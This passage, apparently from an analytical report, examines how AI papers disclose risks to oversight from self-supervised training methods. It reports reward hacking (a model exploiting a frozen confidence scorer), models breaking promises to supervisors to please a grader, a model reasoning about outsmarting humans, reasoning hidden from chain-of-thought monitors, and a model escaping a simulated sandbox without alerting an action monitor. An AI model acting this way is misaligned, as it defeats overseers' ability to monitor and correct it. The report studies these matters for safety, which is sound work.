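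Given those beliefs, spending two hours on a statement is not unreasonable, because authors face a deadline and another experiment might get the paper accepted. Prunkl and colleagues had predicted that researchers would favour the paper over the statement as long as the statement hardly affected acceptance.

Some respondents were scornful. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another expected the statements to become a formality once authors could look at earlier ones for inspiration. Something similar has since happened with a different requirement, the disclosure of AI use. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) reports the same paragraph about AI writing tools in 95 ICLR submissions. That is under 1% of the 12,577 disclosures examined, so outright copying is still rare, though paraphrase would be much harder to detect.

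The survey is small, and its respondents were self-selected. Abuhamad and Rheault circulated it through mailing lists, chat channels and social media, and people with strong feelings about the rule were probably more likely to answer. They did not compare their respondents with NeurIPS authors as a whole. The finding about time is believable mainly because two hours is ample time to write a 138-word statement.

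In *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI or related areas. All 20 said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so proactively. They did it when a form required it or after something had gone wrong. Ten said they didn't spend enough time thinking about consequences, and four said they spent none.

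Many authors assumed somebody else was dealing with the risks. Some relied on their institutional review board, although US rules exclude wider effects on society from these boards' reviews. Doctoral students expected their advisers to spot trouble, while several faculty members believed ethics courses had prepared the students. Others reasoned that their aims were good, or that their work was too obscure for anyone to misuse. One language technology researcher said anyone who wanted to mass-produce fake news would have chosen a different model.

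Do and colleagues recruited people whose research could lead to systems for the public, so the sample leaves out most theorists and probably many who work on general training methods. Those researchers seem unlikely to think about consequences more often than the participants did, since they are further from any user. But they might give different reasons for not doing so, and nobody has asked them in a comparable study.

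### Failures of imagination

Authors may also leave risks out because they try to foresee harm and fail. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, borrow the phrase "failure of imagination" from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who used it for a picture of the future too sparse to capture what actually happens. They read 35 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2020 that were already online as preprints, and noted patterns that worried or encouraged them.

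Several of the worrying patterns apply directly to capability methods. Authors assumed that general-purpose algorithms were neutral and that any harm would come from their users. They treated technical progress as a benefit in itself. Some thought they only had to consider their paper's topic, so they judged work on defending models from attack to be good without further thought. One team acknowledged that its method might fail in extreme circumstances and confuse engineers, but was certain that this would cause no ethical or social harm.

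Boyarskaya and colleagues also found authors who did better. One technical team working on prediction under uncertainty warned that poorly calibrated models, whose stated confidence doesn't match how often they are right, could lead to bad high-stakes decisions. In 2020, the same team listed "over-reliance on fully automated methods", where people give up their own judgement to a machine, among the risks of a related technique in its specialty.

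Boyarskaya and colleagues give examples but do not say how many of the 35 statements showed each pattern, and some authors may have revised their statements before publication. The study's diagnosis is also hard to test, because a reader who sees that a harm is missing cannot tell whether the authors failed to imagine it, judged it unlikely, or preferred not to mention it.

A lack of imagination is probably only part of why papers leave out risks to oversight. Boyarskaya and colleagues give several examples of systems put to new uses, including a tool for rating product reviews that is later used to screen people for suicidal intent. Foreseeing that use takes imagination, but researchers who propose a self-grading method already know that it has no outside check. They may fail to imagine why this would matter to anyone else, in a larger model or after many more rounds of training.

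### The incentive to name minor risks

Prunkl and colleagues suggest that self-interest may also lead researchers to leave risks out. Researchers are under pressure to stress the benefits of their work, and the easiest way to comply with a rule about harms is to discuss minor ones, or ones that don't threaten them or their employers. Companies may also want to avoid legal liability and protect their commercial interests. Prunkl and colleagues add that researchers need not be cynical, since people who want their work to be harmless find reasons to believe it is.

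They wrote before anyone had analysed the published statements, and drew on experience in other fields. The closest precedent was a British funding call in nanoscience, the study of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Applicants had to list any environmental, health, societal or ethical concerns their innovation might raise. Very few addressed environmental effects, and none addressed future effects on society. Most wrote about relatively minor risks such as laboratory safety.

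Ignorance would explain that pattern as well as the incentive does. In interviews, the applicants said they had lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who dealt more fully with larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines, which suggests that a lack of skill was at least part of the problem.

Barnett and colleagues provide better evidence of self-interest. Besides the conference papers, they examined 25 prominent papers on music generation, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen of the 25 included some kind of ethics statement. Only two of those 13 statements discussed copyright infringement as a risk, compared with 45% of the statements with real ethical discussion at the music retrieval conference. Six of the 13 mentioned acquiring data legally, sometimes without elaborating. Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of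 acknowledging even the possibility of infringement. The numbers are very small and the two sets of papers differ in other ways, but copyright is the risk most likely to get a company that trains music models sued.

If incentives work this way, they affect what authors discuss more than whether they write a statement. Ashurst and colleagues found that 7% of papers written entirely by industry researchers opted out, compared with 11% of those written entirely by academics. The industry figure comes from only eight opt-outs, so the difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that companies avoid writing statements.

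A risk to oversight is more awkward for the inventor of a training method to report than a risk of misuse. Misuse reflects badly on the people who do it, so an author can mention deepfakes without casting doubt on the research. But when a method's selling point is that it needs no human ratings, warning about the lack of ratings casts doubt on the contribution itself. This is an inference from what Prunkl and colleagues say about incentives in general, and it is partly undercut by how candid Yuan and colleagues are about their reward.

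Researchers who make small improvements can also dismiss risks on the grounds that little has changed. Nanayakkara and colleagues quote a team that described its method as an improvement on existing capabilities rather than a radical new one, and concluded that it was unlikely to make misuse easier. This is often true of a single paper. But a field can remove human supervision in a series of modest steps, and if researchers compare each step only with the one before, none of them will report the total change.

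### Benefits of having to write something

The rule brought discussion of societal effects into papers that would otherwise have left it out, though much of the writing was thin. Even in Theory, where many authors could skip the requirement, 75% of papers included some kind of statement. Earlier research on influential machine learning papers found that authors very rarely discussed benefits or harms to society. Nanayakkara and colleagues contrast this with the impact statements, which, taken together, did discuss them.

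Some authors also valued the exercise. In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, some supporters of the requirement thought the reflection was the most useful part, and one said that it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". When asked what would have helped them most, 92% of respondents wanted examples of good statements. This suggests that they didn't consider the exercise pointless, though they may just have wanted something to copy.

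The interviews by Do and colleagues also support this. If researchers consider consequences only when a form requires it, they may stop considering them once the form is removed. But one interviewee complained that a statement makes researchers think about these issues when they are writing, not when they are designing a study. Another called it a bandage on a deeper wound, because it doesn't lead anybody to ask whether the project should go ahead.

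None of these studies followed authors afterwards to see whether writing a statement changed their next project. Do and colleagues found researchers who had changed course, but mostly in response to consequences that had already occurred. Of the 18 who had seen unintended consequences after testing or releasing their work, 13 described how this affected later decisions, and three of those had abandoned a project or an idea. One doctoral student moved to a new topic after reading Reddit comments about a video of the research. Inventors of a training method that weakens oversight are less likely to get such feedback, because the people who use the finished model never see how it was trained.

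## How can training without external supervision weaken oversight?

Leaving a risk out of a paper matters only if the risk is real. It is fairly easy to describe how training without external supervision could weaken oversight, but much harder to find measurements of how often it does.

When people rate a model's answers, their ratings determine which answers it learns to give. Raters may also notice errors, since they did not produce the answers themselves. Each batch of ratings gives developers a chance to look at the results and intervene. To do any of this well on hard problems, people also need to be able to read the model's reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call the chain of thought. A new method may remove one part of this oversight and leave the rest.

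| Method | Target | Check for errors | Readable reasoning | Chance to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model judges its own answers | The model's own scores | The same scores | Kept | Between rounds |
| Majority vote or confidence | The model's most common or most confident answer | None | Kept | Whenever developers pause training |
| Self-generated problems | Answers to problems the model sets | A program that runs code | Kept | People no longer vet the problems first |
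| Reasoning in internal states | Can stay external | Can stay external | Partly lost | Often only once the model acts |

### A model that judges its own answers

In Yuan and colleagues' 2024 self-rewarding experiment, people supplied only the starting examples. A fixed older model then wrote new instructions, and the model in training wrote four answers to each and graded every answer out of five, three times. The researchers averaged the grades, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, dropped ties, and trained the model to favour the higher-scoring answer. The new model then wrote and graded the answers for the next round. The first self-graded round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

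The marking scheme gave points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It had no separate criterion for truth, though a grader might consider truth under expertise. Self-training didn't improve the model's results in mathematics and logical reasoning, where a useful-looking answer can easily be wrong. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their approach mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

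The method removes both the outside target and the outside check, so the model can reinforce errors it can't detect. If it has learned a false claim about a medicine, it will tend to repeat the claim and then score it highly. Human raters also make mistakes, but not all the same ones as the model. The judge also changes with every round, so its faults can change while developers study them, whereas a separate judge that is trained once and then frozen keeps the same faults.

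Later researchers extended the idea to mathematics. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model grade individual steps of a solution. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds and Lopez (2025) had a model write practice problems, solve them and grade its own solutions. They report an 8% improvement for a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Their method relies on the fact that checking a solution can be much easier than finding one, and they found that self-grading stayed consistent with formal verification. This result is encouraging for integrals, which anyone can check by differentiating, but few tasks outside mathematics and programming are so easy to check.

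### Reward from a majority vote

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on a test's questions without the answers or a judge. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and the training algorithm makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. In this method, the model answers each question 64 times, and a program extracts the final answers and treats the most common one as correct. Each answer that matches it receives a reward of 1, and the others receive 0. The algorithm trains the model on 32 of the 64 answers and repeats the process with the updated model.

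The method raised one seven-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, from 12.9% to 40.2%. It also raised the model's score on MATH-500, an easier set of problems, from 46.7% to 83.4%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, however, the model's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

A vote among a model's answers can teach the model even when it is right only one time in eight, probably because its wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If three of ten answers are correct and the other seven are all different, the vote picks the correct answer even though the model is usually wrong.

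Rewarding answers for matching the majority fails when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose six of ten sampled answers give the same wrong number and four give the right one. The six wrong answers earn a reward of 1, and the four right ones earn 0. The algorithm then subtracts a baseline, the group's average reward of 0.6, from each reward. The result, called the advantage, determines whether the algorithm makes an answer more or less likely.

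| Answer | Advantage with majority vote | Advantage with an answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (six of ten) | 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 | 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 |
| Right (four of ten) | 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 | 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 |

With an answer key, training on these ten answers would correct the model. With the vote, it strengthens the error. (The algorithm that Zuo and colleagues used also divides the advantages by the spread of the rewards, which changes their size but not their sign.)

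The training record would not reveal this, because the average reward is the share of answers that agree with the majority. If the wrong answer spreads from six in ten to eight in ten, the average reward climbs from 0.6 to 0.8 while accuracy falls from 40% to 20%. A developer watching the reward would think training was going well. Once all ten answers agree, every advantage is zero, so the model stops learning from that question and the error remains.

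When a model's most common answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the majority vote less reliable. If the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one otherwise, the wrong answer wins the vote about 63% of the time with ten samples and about 93% of the time with 64. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between chance error from a limited number of samples and bias in the majority answer the model would give with unlimited samples. They say the bias generally can't be identified without external supervision, so their improvement addresses only chance error. It matched or beat the strongest earlier version in 24 of 30 comparisons.

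Other successors show that the problem is now well known. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that on complex tasks the majority answer may reflect a systematic mistake. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only if it meets strict agreement criteria. A high enough threshold would skip the question in the example, but not a question on which nine in ten answers share the same error. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and uses an outside tool to correct it. *TTVS* (2026), however, keeps the plain majority vote and calls the resulting reward "robust".

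Zuo and colleagues had the correct answers to the competition problems and could measure accuracy after training, so a wrong answer did not in itself weaken oversight. But the method is meant for training on questions that nobody has answered, where developers would lose their easiest way of noticing that a model had got worse.

### Reward from the model's own confidence

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduces Intuitor, which replaces the vote with a measure of how sure the model is. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The measure, called "self-certainty", is zero when these probabilities are all equal and rises as they become less even. Intuitor samples several answers to a question, compares their scores, and makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

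Unlike voting, which requires answers to agree with one another, Intuitor can give the highest reward to an answer the model produced with great confidence, even if no other sample agrees. The method may also make the model's confidence less useful for oversight. A developer who sends a model's least confident answers to a human expert relies on the model being less confident when it is wrong, but Intuitor rewards confidence whether or not the answer is correct.

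### Problems that the model sets itself

*Absolute Zero* (2025) trains a model on problems the model invents itself, with no human-made training data for them. The model looks at earlier examples and proposes a new task about a short computer program. The task is to find the program's output, an input that would produce a given output, or the program itself. A code executor runs each proposal to confirm that it works, gives the same result every time and passes a safety screen. The same model then tries to solve the tasks and learns from the results.

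The method keeps a strict outside check on the model's answers, despite its reputation for needing nothing from outside. An executor runs the programs, so the model can't influence their output, and a wrong answer is still marked wrong however often the model gives it. But people no longer choose the problems. With an ordinary dataset, developers can read the problems before training starts and remove any they don't like. Here the problems appear during training, and the executor can confirm that a task is well formed but not that it teaches anything desirable.

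### Reasoning in internal states

A standard language model passes each word through a fixed stack of layers. For a long calculation, it needs to write down intermediate results and read them back. In a looped model, the same layers process the internal state several times before the model writes the next word. The extra loops let it do more computation without writing anything down.

Developers who train a looped model lose part of its written reasoning, and with it the chance to spot a bad plan before the model carries it out. This happens even if they train the model entirely on human labels and check every answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called readable reasoning a promising but fragile opportunity for safety, and asked the developers of leading models to consider how their design decisions affect it.

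Monitorability is the extent to which people can tell what a model is doing from the evidence it leaves, especially its written reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares monitorability at different numbers of loops in two Ouro models on eight tasks. Extra loops may also make a model less competent or its text shorter, and either change could affect monitorability. Between four and eight loops, however, changes in monitorability showed no significant correlation with changes in the models' pass rates or the length of their reasoning. The design is a useful example for other papers because it separates the effect of the architecture from these two other explanations.

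### Safety after self-training

The most direct evidence comes from tests of models before and after self-training. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that safety declined in every model tested after training on self-generated data, and that the decline grew as training continued. In a related test, an agent that had learned from a self-generated curriculum became less safe in most risk categories on a benchmark for computer-use agents.

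These results concern the methods in question, but they don't isolate the cause. Comparing each model before and after training doesn't show whether the lack of outside supervision caused the damage or whether any further training on narrow tasks would have done the same. Testing this would require training a second copy of each model for just as long on problems that people had chosen and marked.

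*SEABench* (2026) compares self-evolving agents with agents that do not evolve. The self-evolving agents improve themselves without changing the weights of the underlying model. In 3,435 attempts each, the self-evolving agents had 1,105 safety failures (32%) and the other agents had 833 (24%). On a separate set of 720 tests, the self-evolving agents completed 47.2% of tasks, compared with 35.7% for the others. This looks like a trade-off between ability and safety, but it is only indirect evidence about training methods such as majority voting, which do change the weights. *SEABench* also demonstrates a safeguard, monitoring the agents' reasoning, which would be less useful for a model that does more of its reasoning internally.

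### Models that learn what the grader wants

An outside grader doesn't guarantee that a model learns what its developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether OpenAI's o3 was trying to do its task properly or to get a high score from the grading program. It uses versions of the model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Both aims lead to the same behaviour when the grader rewards good work.

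The researchers therefore trained one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. Both then faced coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So beliefs about the grader made a difference of 78 percentage points late in training, compared with 16 earlier.

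The same trend appeared in harmless choices of coding style across 14 evaluations, though its strength varied. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

This finding concerns reinforcement learning in general. The grader was outside the model, and Højmark and colleagues did not study self-grading or majority votes. The finding weakens any simple argument that external supervision keeps a model safe, because the model learned to score well rather than to do what the supervisor intended. But it is also a reason to worry about flawed graders, such as a majority vote that rewards a shared error. Højmark and colleagues argue that a model of this kind will pursue what looks correct to a flawed grader over what is correct.

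A wrong reward may affect the written reasoning too. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies faulty rewards as one cause of reasoning that is hard to monitor. If that holds for majority voting, the errors that voting reinforces would come with explanations that make them harder to find. This is well worth testing, and the test would be fairly easy because researchers have answer keys for the usual benchmarks.

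### Reasoning that no longer appears in the text

The largest measured changes in monitorability come from work on leading models, and most have little to do with removing human labels. These changes matter because reading a model's reasoning is a good way to supervise it. *Monitoring Monitorability* (ICML 2026) found that monitors that read the chain of thought outperform those that see only actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

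OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined two stand-ins for monitorability: how much a model can work out without writing anything down, and how far it can control what its written reasoning contains. Models that had become better at predicting text during pretraining, the initial stage of learning from a huge body of text, could also work out more without writing, and some changes of architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the written reasoning.

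Only the result on model-generated data is closely relevant to self-training, and even there a developer might have people or programs check the data first. The result on pretraining applies to almost everyone who builds a language model. If models become harder to monitor as they get better at predicting text, a rule that covered only methods without human labels would leave out a major cause.

The evidence on models' control over their written reasoning is also less settled than the evidence on unwritten reasoning. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought, and that they quickly got worse at it with more training after pretraining. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control with monitorability in 12 models on six evaluations, and found that the relationship depended on the choice of task and evaluation. A model's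 control over its reasoning is therefore weak evidence of how well a monitor would work.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested leading models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gives the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best previously tested model could only solve problems that would take the student about six minutes.

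*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* supports the same conclusion with a less precise estimate. It puts the figure between eight minutes and an hour, a wide range because Astra solved nearly everything in the test suite. The same researchers had forecast, from data up to April 2026, that models could pass seven minutes by 2028, but Astra did so within months. Since specialists were wrong by more than a year, it would be harsh to fault a training paper for failing to predict this.

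Astra may also reason in internal states. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, cites a press report that Astra is a looped model. If so, its result reflects both its architecture and better pretraining, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed.

AISI also tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of its runs in which it refused to try. An unnamed developer's newer model managed 32%, so the rate doesn't rise steadily with newer models, and the monitor caught nearly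 all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The test measures what models can do when told to escape, not how often they would try, and it doesn't show which part of their training gave them the ability.

### The case for fewer human labels

Human ratings are not always the best form of supervision. Raters get tired, and a long, assured answer may impress them more than a short correct one, while a program that runs code applies the same test every time. On this view, *Absolute Zero* has better supervision than many methods that use people, at least for programming. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) suggests that training with automatic checkers may also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. The main limit is that a checker usually tests only the final answer, and a model can reach a right answer in a way its developers would not accept.

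Needing fewer labels could also free people to do harder checks. Suppose a team trains on 500 unlabelled problems by majority vote, so people don't have to solve them all. If 10% of the majority answers are wrong and experts check 50 at random, the chance that they find no errors is about 0.4%. They would learn that the votes contain a bias, which the training record can't show, and could spend the time saved on the problems where a mistake would do most harm. But the sample would miss most of the errors, and the experts must be able to recognise a right answer. The benefit also depends on the team using the time saved for checking, when it could instead train on ten times as many problems.

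Training without labels can also make a model easier to oversee. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output, using neither labels nor a monitor. They tested it on three models that earlier training had made harder to monitor, for example by compressing their reasoning, and monitorability improved in all three. The extra stage also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. The paper cautions that further work must establish how well the gains survive continued training, particularly as models get better at reasoning without text.

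## What did the papers behind such methods say about their risks?

Researchers who introduce a training method usually know better than anyone where its supervision comes from and how it failed in early runs. Five papers give an idea of how they use that knowledge. Four introduced methods described above: Yuan and colleagues' model that judges its own answers, Zuo and colleagues' use of majority votes, the reward from confidence (Intuitor) in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, and the problems that a model sets itself in *Absolute Zero*. The fifth, *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, November 2026), describes AI agents that improve a search ranking model at Meta largely on their own.

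These papers are well-known examples and one recent case, not a systematic sample, and only one comes from ICML. They illustrate how authors write about risk but cannot show how often they do it well. The comparison uses the ICML text of Yuan and colleagues' paper and the preprints of the other four. Two of those four, on majority votes and self-set problems, appeared at NeurIPS 2025, which required authors to complete a checklist. Their checklist answers may add to what the preprints contain. The preprint of *MLE Agents* includes a completed NeurIPS checklist.

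### GPT-3 and the longest statement of 2020

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 had the fullest early impact statement of any capability paper, at 4,337 words. Ashurst and colleagues found that this statement alone raised the average length for the conference's 35 language processing papers from 223 words to 340.

The statement covered deliberate misuse, fairness and bias, and energy use. None of these topics is people's ability to supervise the model.

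This selection was sensible at the time. GPT-3 learned by predicting existing text and did not grade its own work, and developers did not yet read a model's written reasoning to see what it was doing. The selection looks less complete now because GPT-3 was an advance in pretraining, and such advances also let models work out more without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less useful for monitoring. Even a longer statement could hardly have anticipated this, because that kind of monitoring did not exist yet.

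### Scores for five papers

The table puts the same four questions to the passage in which each team discussed risks or limitations.

| Paper | Passage | Mechanism | Conditions | Measurement or safeguard | Ahead of common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Impact statement and limitations | Partly: no safety criteria in the reward | No | Partly: safety tests, and self-grading for safety | Partly |
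| Zuo and colleagues | Limitations | No | Partly: two influences on performance | No | No forecast |
| *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* | Ethics statement | No | No | No | No forecast |
| *Absolute Zero* | Closing discussion | No | Partly: one model named | Partly: a call for oversight | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Broader impact section and checklist answer | No: five risks named but not explained | No | Yes: fresh tests, records and human accountability | No |

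No passage answers all four questions, and none explains how its method could weaken oversight. Another reader might raise or lower some of the "partly" scores. The "yes" for *Absolute Zero* is also debatable because people had worried about self-improving machines long before 2025, but that score is based on a specific observation the researchers made while testing a new method.

Of the five teams, only Yuan and colleagues wrote under a rule that requires an impact statement. Theirs is about 200 words long and ends with the hope of feedback better than people can give and training data that is "potentially safer". Their most useful remark on oversight is under "Limitations", where they note that they used one language model to reward answers and another to evaluate the results, and that this might need a deeper analysis even though the models were different. If both models favour long answers,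 for example, the evaluation will count that bias as an improvement. The preprint also called the results "preliminary", but the published version does not.

### The "uh-oh moment"

*Absolute Zero* gives the clearest warning about oversight, in its results and closing discussion. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on problems it set itself, and its reasoning then included an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this the "uh-oh moment" and reported several instances of worrying reasoning from the same model. They listed as a limitation that they had not addressed how to manage a system of self-improving parts safely. They also wrote that their approach reduces the human work of choosing tasks but still needs oversight.

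The warning was candid, since the paper's main attraction is that the method needs no human data. The warning describes what happened, identifies the model, and acknowledges that the researchers had no remedy. The incident is harder to interpret, since a language model can write a sinister sentence because it has learned from a lot of science fiction. The warning doesn't report how often the model wrote such sentences, or whether it already did so before this training. The team could have given the original Llama model the same problems and counted the sinister sentences.

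Another finding in the paper would have strengthened its warning. Larger models gained more from the method, with the average score rising by 5.7 points for a model with three billion parameters, 10.2 points for one with seven billion and 13.2 points for one with fourteen billion. The researchers called this encouraging, and for capability it is, but it also gives developers the most reason to use the method on their most capable models, where a fault would do the most damage.

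The researchers also suggested getting feedback from other sources, such as the web, simulators or the real world. That would replace the method's strongest safeguard, the program that runs code, with sources that a model may be able to influence. If the researchers had connected this proposal to their safety concern, they would have attached a condition to their warning, and other teams would have known what to test before replacing that program.

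### An ethics statement that foresees no harm

The ethics statement in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* is the weakest of the five passages. In four sentences, the researchers wrote that they had used public data and open models, that their work was a step toward "more transparent and robust AI systems", that anyone could examine their code, and that they foresaw no direct negative effects on society. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, where the statement was optional.

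Just before this statement, in the paper's conclusion, the researchers looked forward to agents that keep improving themselves "even as they approach or surpass the limits of human oversight". They meant this as a benefit. In the introduction, they wrote that people may find superhuman models hard to evaluate, and gave this as a reason for models to learn from internal signals.

Two other teams argued similarly. Yuan and colleagues wanted "superhuman feedback", and the summary of *Absolute Zero* suggests that a superintelligent system might learn little from tasks that people set. Three of the five teams had therefore thought about models that people can't easily supervise, and had used the prospect to justify their methods. Because they had imagined this difficulty, a failure of imagination doesn't explain well why they mostly treated it as a problem for training and not for the people who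 would have to control the result.

The Intuitor experiments also showed reward hacking. In one test, the researchers measured confidence with a frozen copy of the original model instead of the model in training. After about 100 updates, the model in training learned to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer. Answers suddenly grew longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the scoring model was updated along with the model in training, and the researchers concluded that these updates prevent such exploitation.

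That result favours the method, because the model learned to exploit a fault in the frozen judge, which might have seemed safer than a changing one. Another result supports the researchers' optimism. On a set of mathematics problems, a model trained with Intuitor was more confident overall than one trained with an answer key, but its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. This counts against the worry that rewarding confidence makes it useless as a warning sign, at least on problems similar to those in training.

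Even so, the ethics statement left out what the team knew. The researchers had seen a model exploit the confidence score, which a jump in answer length revealed. They also expected that training larger models would probably require regular updates to the scoring model. They could have used these facts to give a mechanism, a condition and a measurement in two or three sentences. The word "direct" may explain the omission, since a small model that exploits its score on mathematics problems harms nobody directly.

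### Majority votes and reward hacking

Zuo and colleagues listed two limitations, both about performance. They wanted to study further how a model's prior knowledge and the training settings affect the results. They described failures more fully elsewhere in the paper, reporting that some runs failed because of unsuitable settings and that the method helped less on harder problems. For one small model, the method raised accuracy by 45.4 percentage points on the easiest level of a mathematics benchmark and by 16.8 on the hardest.

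They also wrote that majority voting "mitigates reward hacking" because the reward comes from the model itself. Voting does guard against some tricks, since a long or flattering explanation earns an answer no extra votes, but it doesn't protect against an error that most of the answers share.

The paper's analysis came close to revealing this problem. On the AIME competition problems, the vote initially picked the correct answer only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. This happened because wrong answers varied so much that the most common answer made up just 16.6% of the total. Even when the vote picks a wrong answer, any different wrong answer fails to match it and correctly gets no reward.

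Suppose that on one question 17% of the answers share the same wrong number, 10% are right, and 73% are wrong in various other ways. The shared wrong number wins the vote, so the answers that give it are rewarded and the right answers are not. The other wrong answers correctly receive nothing, so 73% of the rewards are correct. If training then increases the share of answers with that wrong number to 60% while 10% remain right, only the remaining 30% receive the correct reward.

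Disagreement among wrong answers protects the method, but training rewards agreement and so can weaken this protection. In the AIME experiment, reward accuracy stayed above 75%, so the damage was limited. Zuo and colleagues' explanation of why the method works also implies that it fails when wrong answers agree, but they did not warn about this. They proposed extending the method to massive unlabelled datasets and to scientific reasoning, where nobody could calculate reward accuracy.

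### A checklist answer of "No"

*MLE Agents* describes a different kind of reduced supervision. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 proposes a change to a ranking model, writes the code, trains the new model and keeps the change if a test score improves enough. In 31 days, the system completed 1,097 experiments and accepted 325 changes. In a live test, the final model increased the number of searches by 0.23% (±0.15). The training signal still comes from outside the system, in records of what users did. But people have a smaller part in the research because the agent doesn't wait for their approval. Engineers set the objective, occasionally redirect the search, and review the final model.

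Li and colleagues answered "No" when the NeurIPS checklist asked whether they had discussed both positive and negative effects on society. They explained that the paper did not yet concretely discuss five risks: reward misspecification (an objective that rewards the wrong thing), adaptive overfitting (tuning a model to a test by using it repeatedly), unsafe model changes, increased use of computing power, and unequal effects on users.

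This answer is more informative than many that say "yes", but it understates how thorough the paper is. Li and colleagues had encountered the first risk themselves. An earlier version of the system was optimised for a score based on clicks, which gave too much credit for predicting where users were obviously going anyway. Its apparent improvements did not reliably carry over to live use. Engineers diagnosed the problem and replaced the objective with one that better matched users' later behaviour.

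The paper also contains material on other risks from the list. The campaign took about 360,000 hours of processor time. The agent judged all its changes on the same fixed test data, which can lead to overfitting, but the live test provided an independent check. The final model also made the page slower to appear, and Li and colleagues noted that an agent told only to improve quality does not mention such drawbacks unprompted. The slowdown is a small harm, but an agent could also fail to mention a more serious one. Only the risk of unequal effects on users is missing from their results.

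The team had therefore observed a mechanism behind the problem, a condition under which it occurred and a way to detect it. They did not connect these observations to the risks on the form, and the checklist gave them little reason to do more.

Li and colleagues' broader impact section is strongest on safeguards. They want researchers to verify agents' results with live tests or data held back from the search, keep lasting records of every experiment and decision, and make people explicitly accountable for what agents produce. They followed the second recommendation by saving each accepted change separately, so someone can replay the model's development step by step. Such records matter because the agent corrected itself unreliably, and an engineer who looked only at the final model could easily miss a harmful change. In one case, the agent reversed a change only after 18 later experiments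 had shown that it did more harm than good.

### Later evidence on accuracy and safety

Other researchers soon began trying to fix these methods. *What If Consensus Lies?* lists four attempts from 2025 to make training on unlabelled questions more stable or its rewards more reliable, and warns that voting can amplify noise when agreement is weak. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wu, Tan and colleagues reported at ICML 2026 that the correct answers to complex problems are often in the minority, so majority voting undervalues them. Zuo also returned to the subject in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), which addresses a question that the original paper had left to future work. By November 2026, Wang and colleagues could cite documented patterns of failure and collapse, but they added that the field still had no formal account of when the labels a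 model generates for itself are reliable.

Self-rewarding models received similar attention. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *CREAM*, proposed a version with an added constraint based on consistency.

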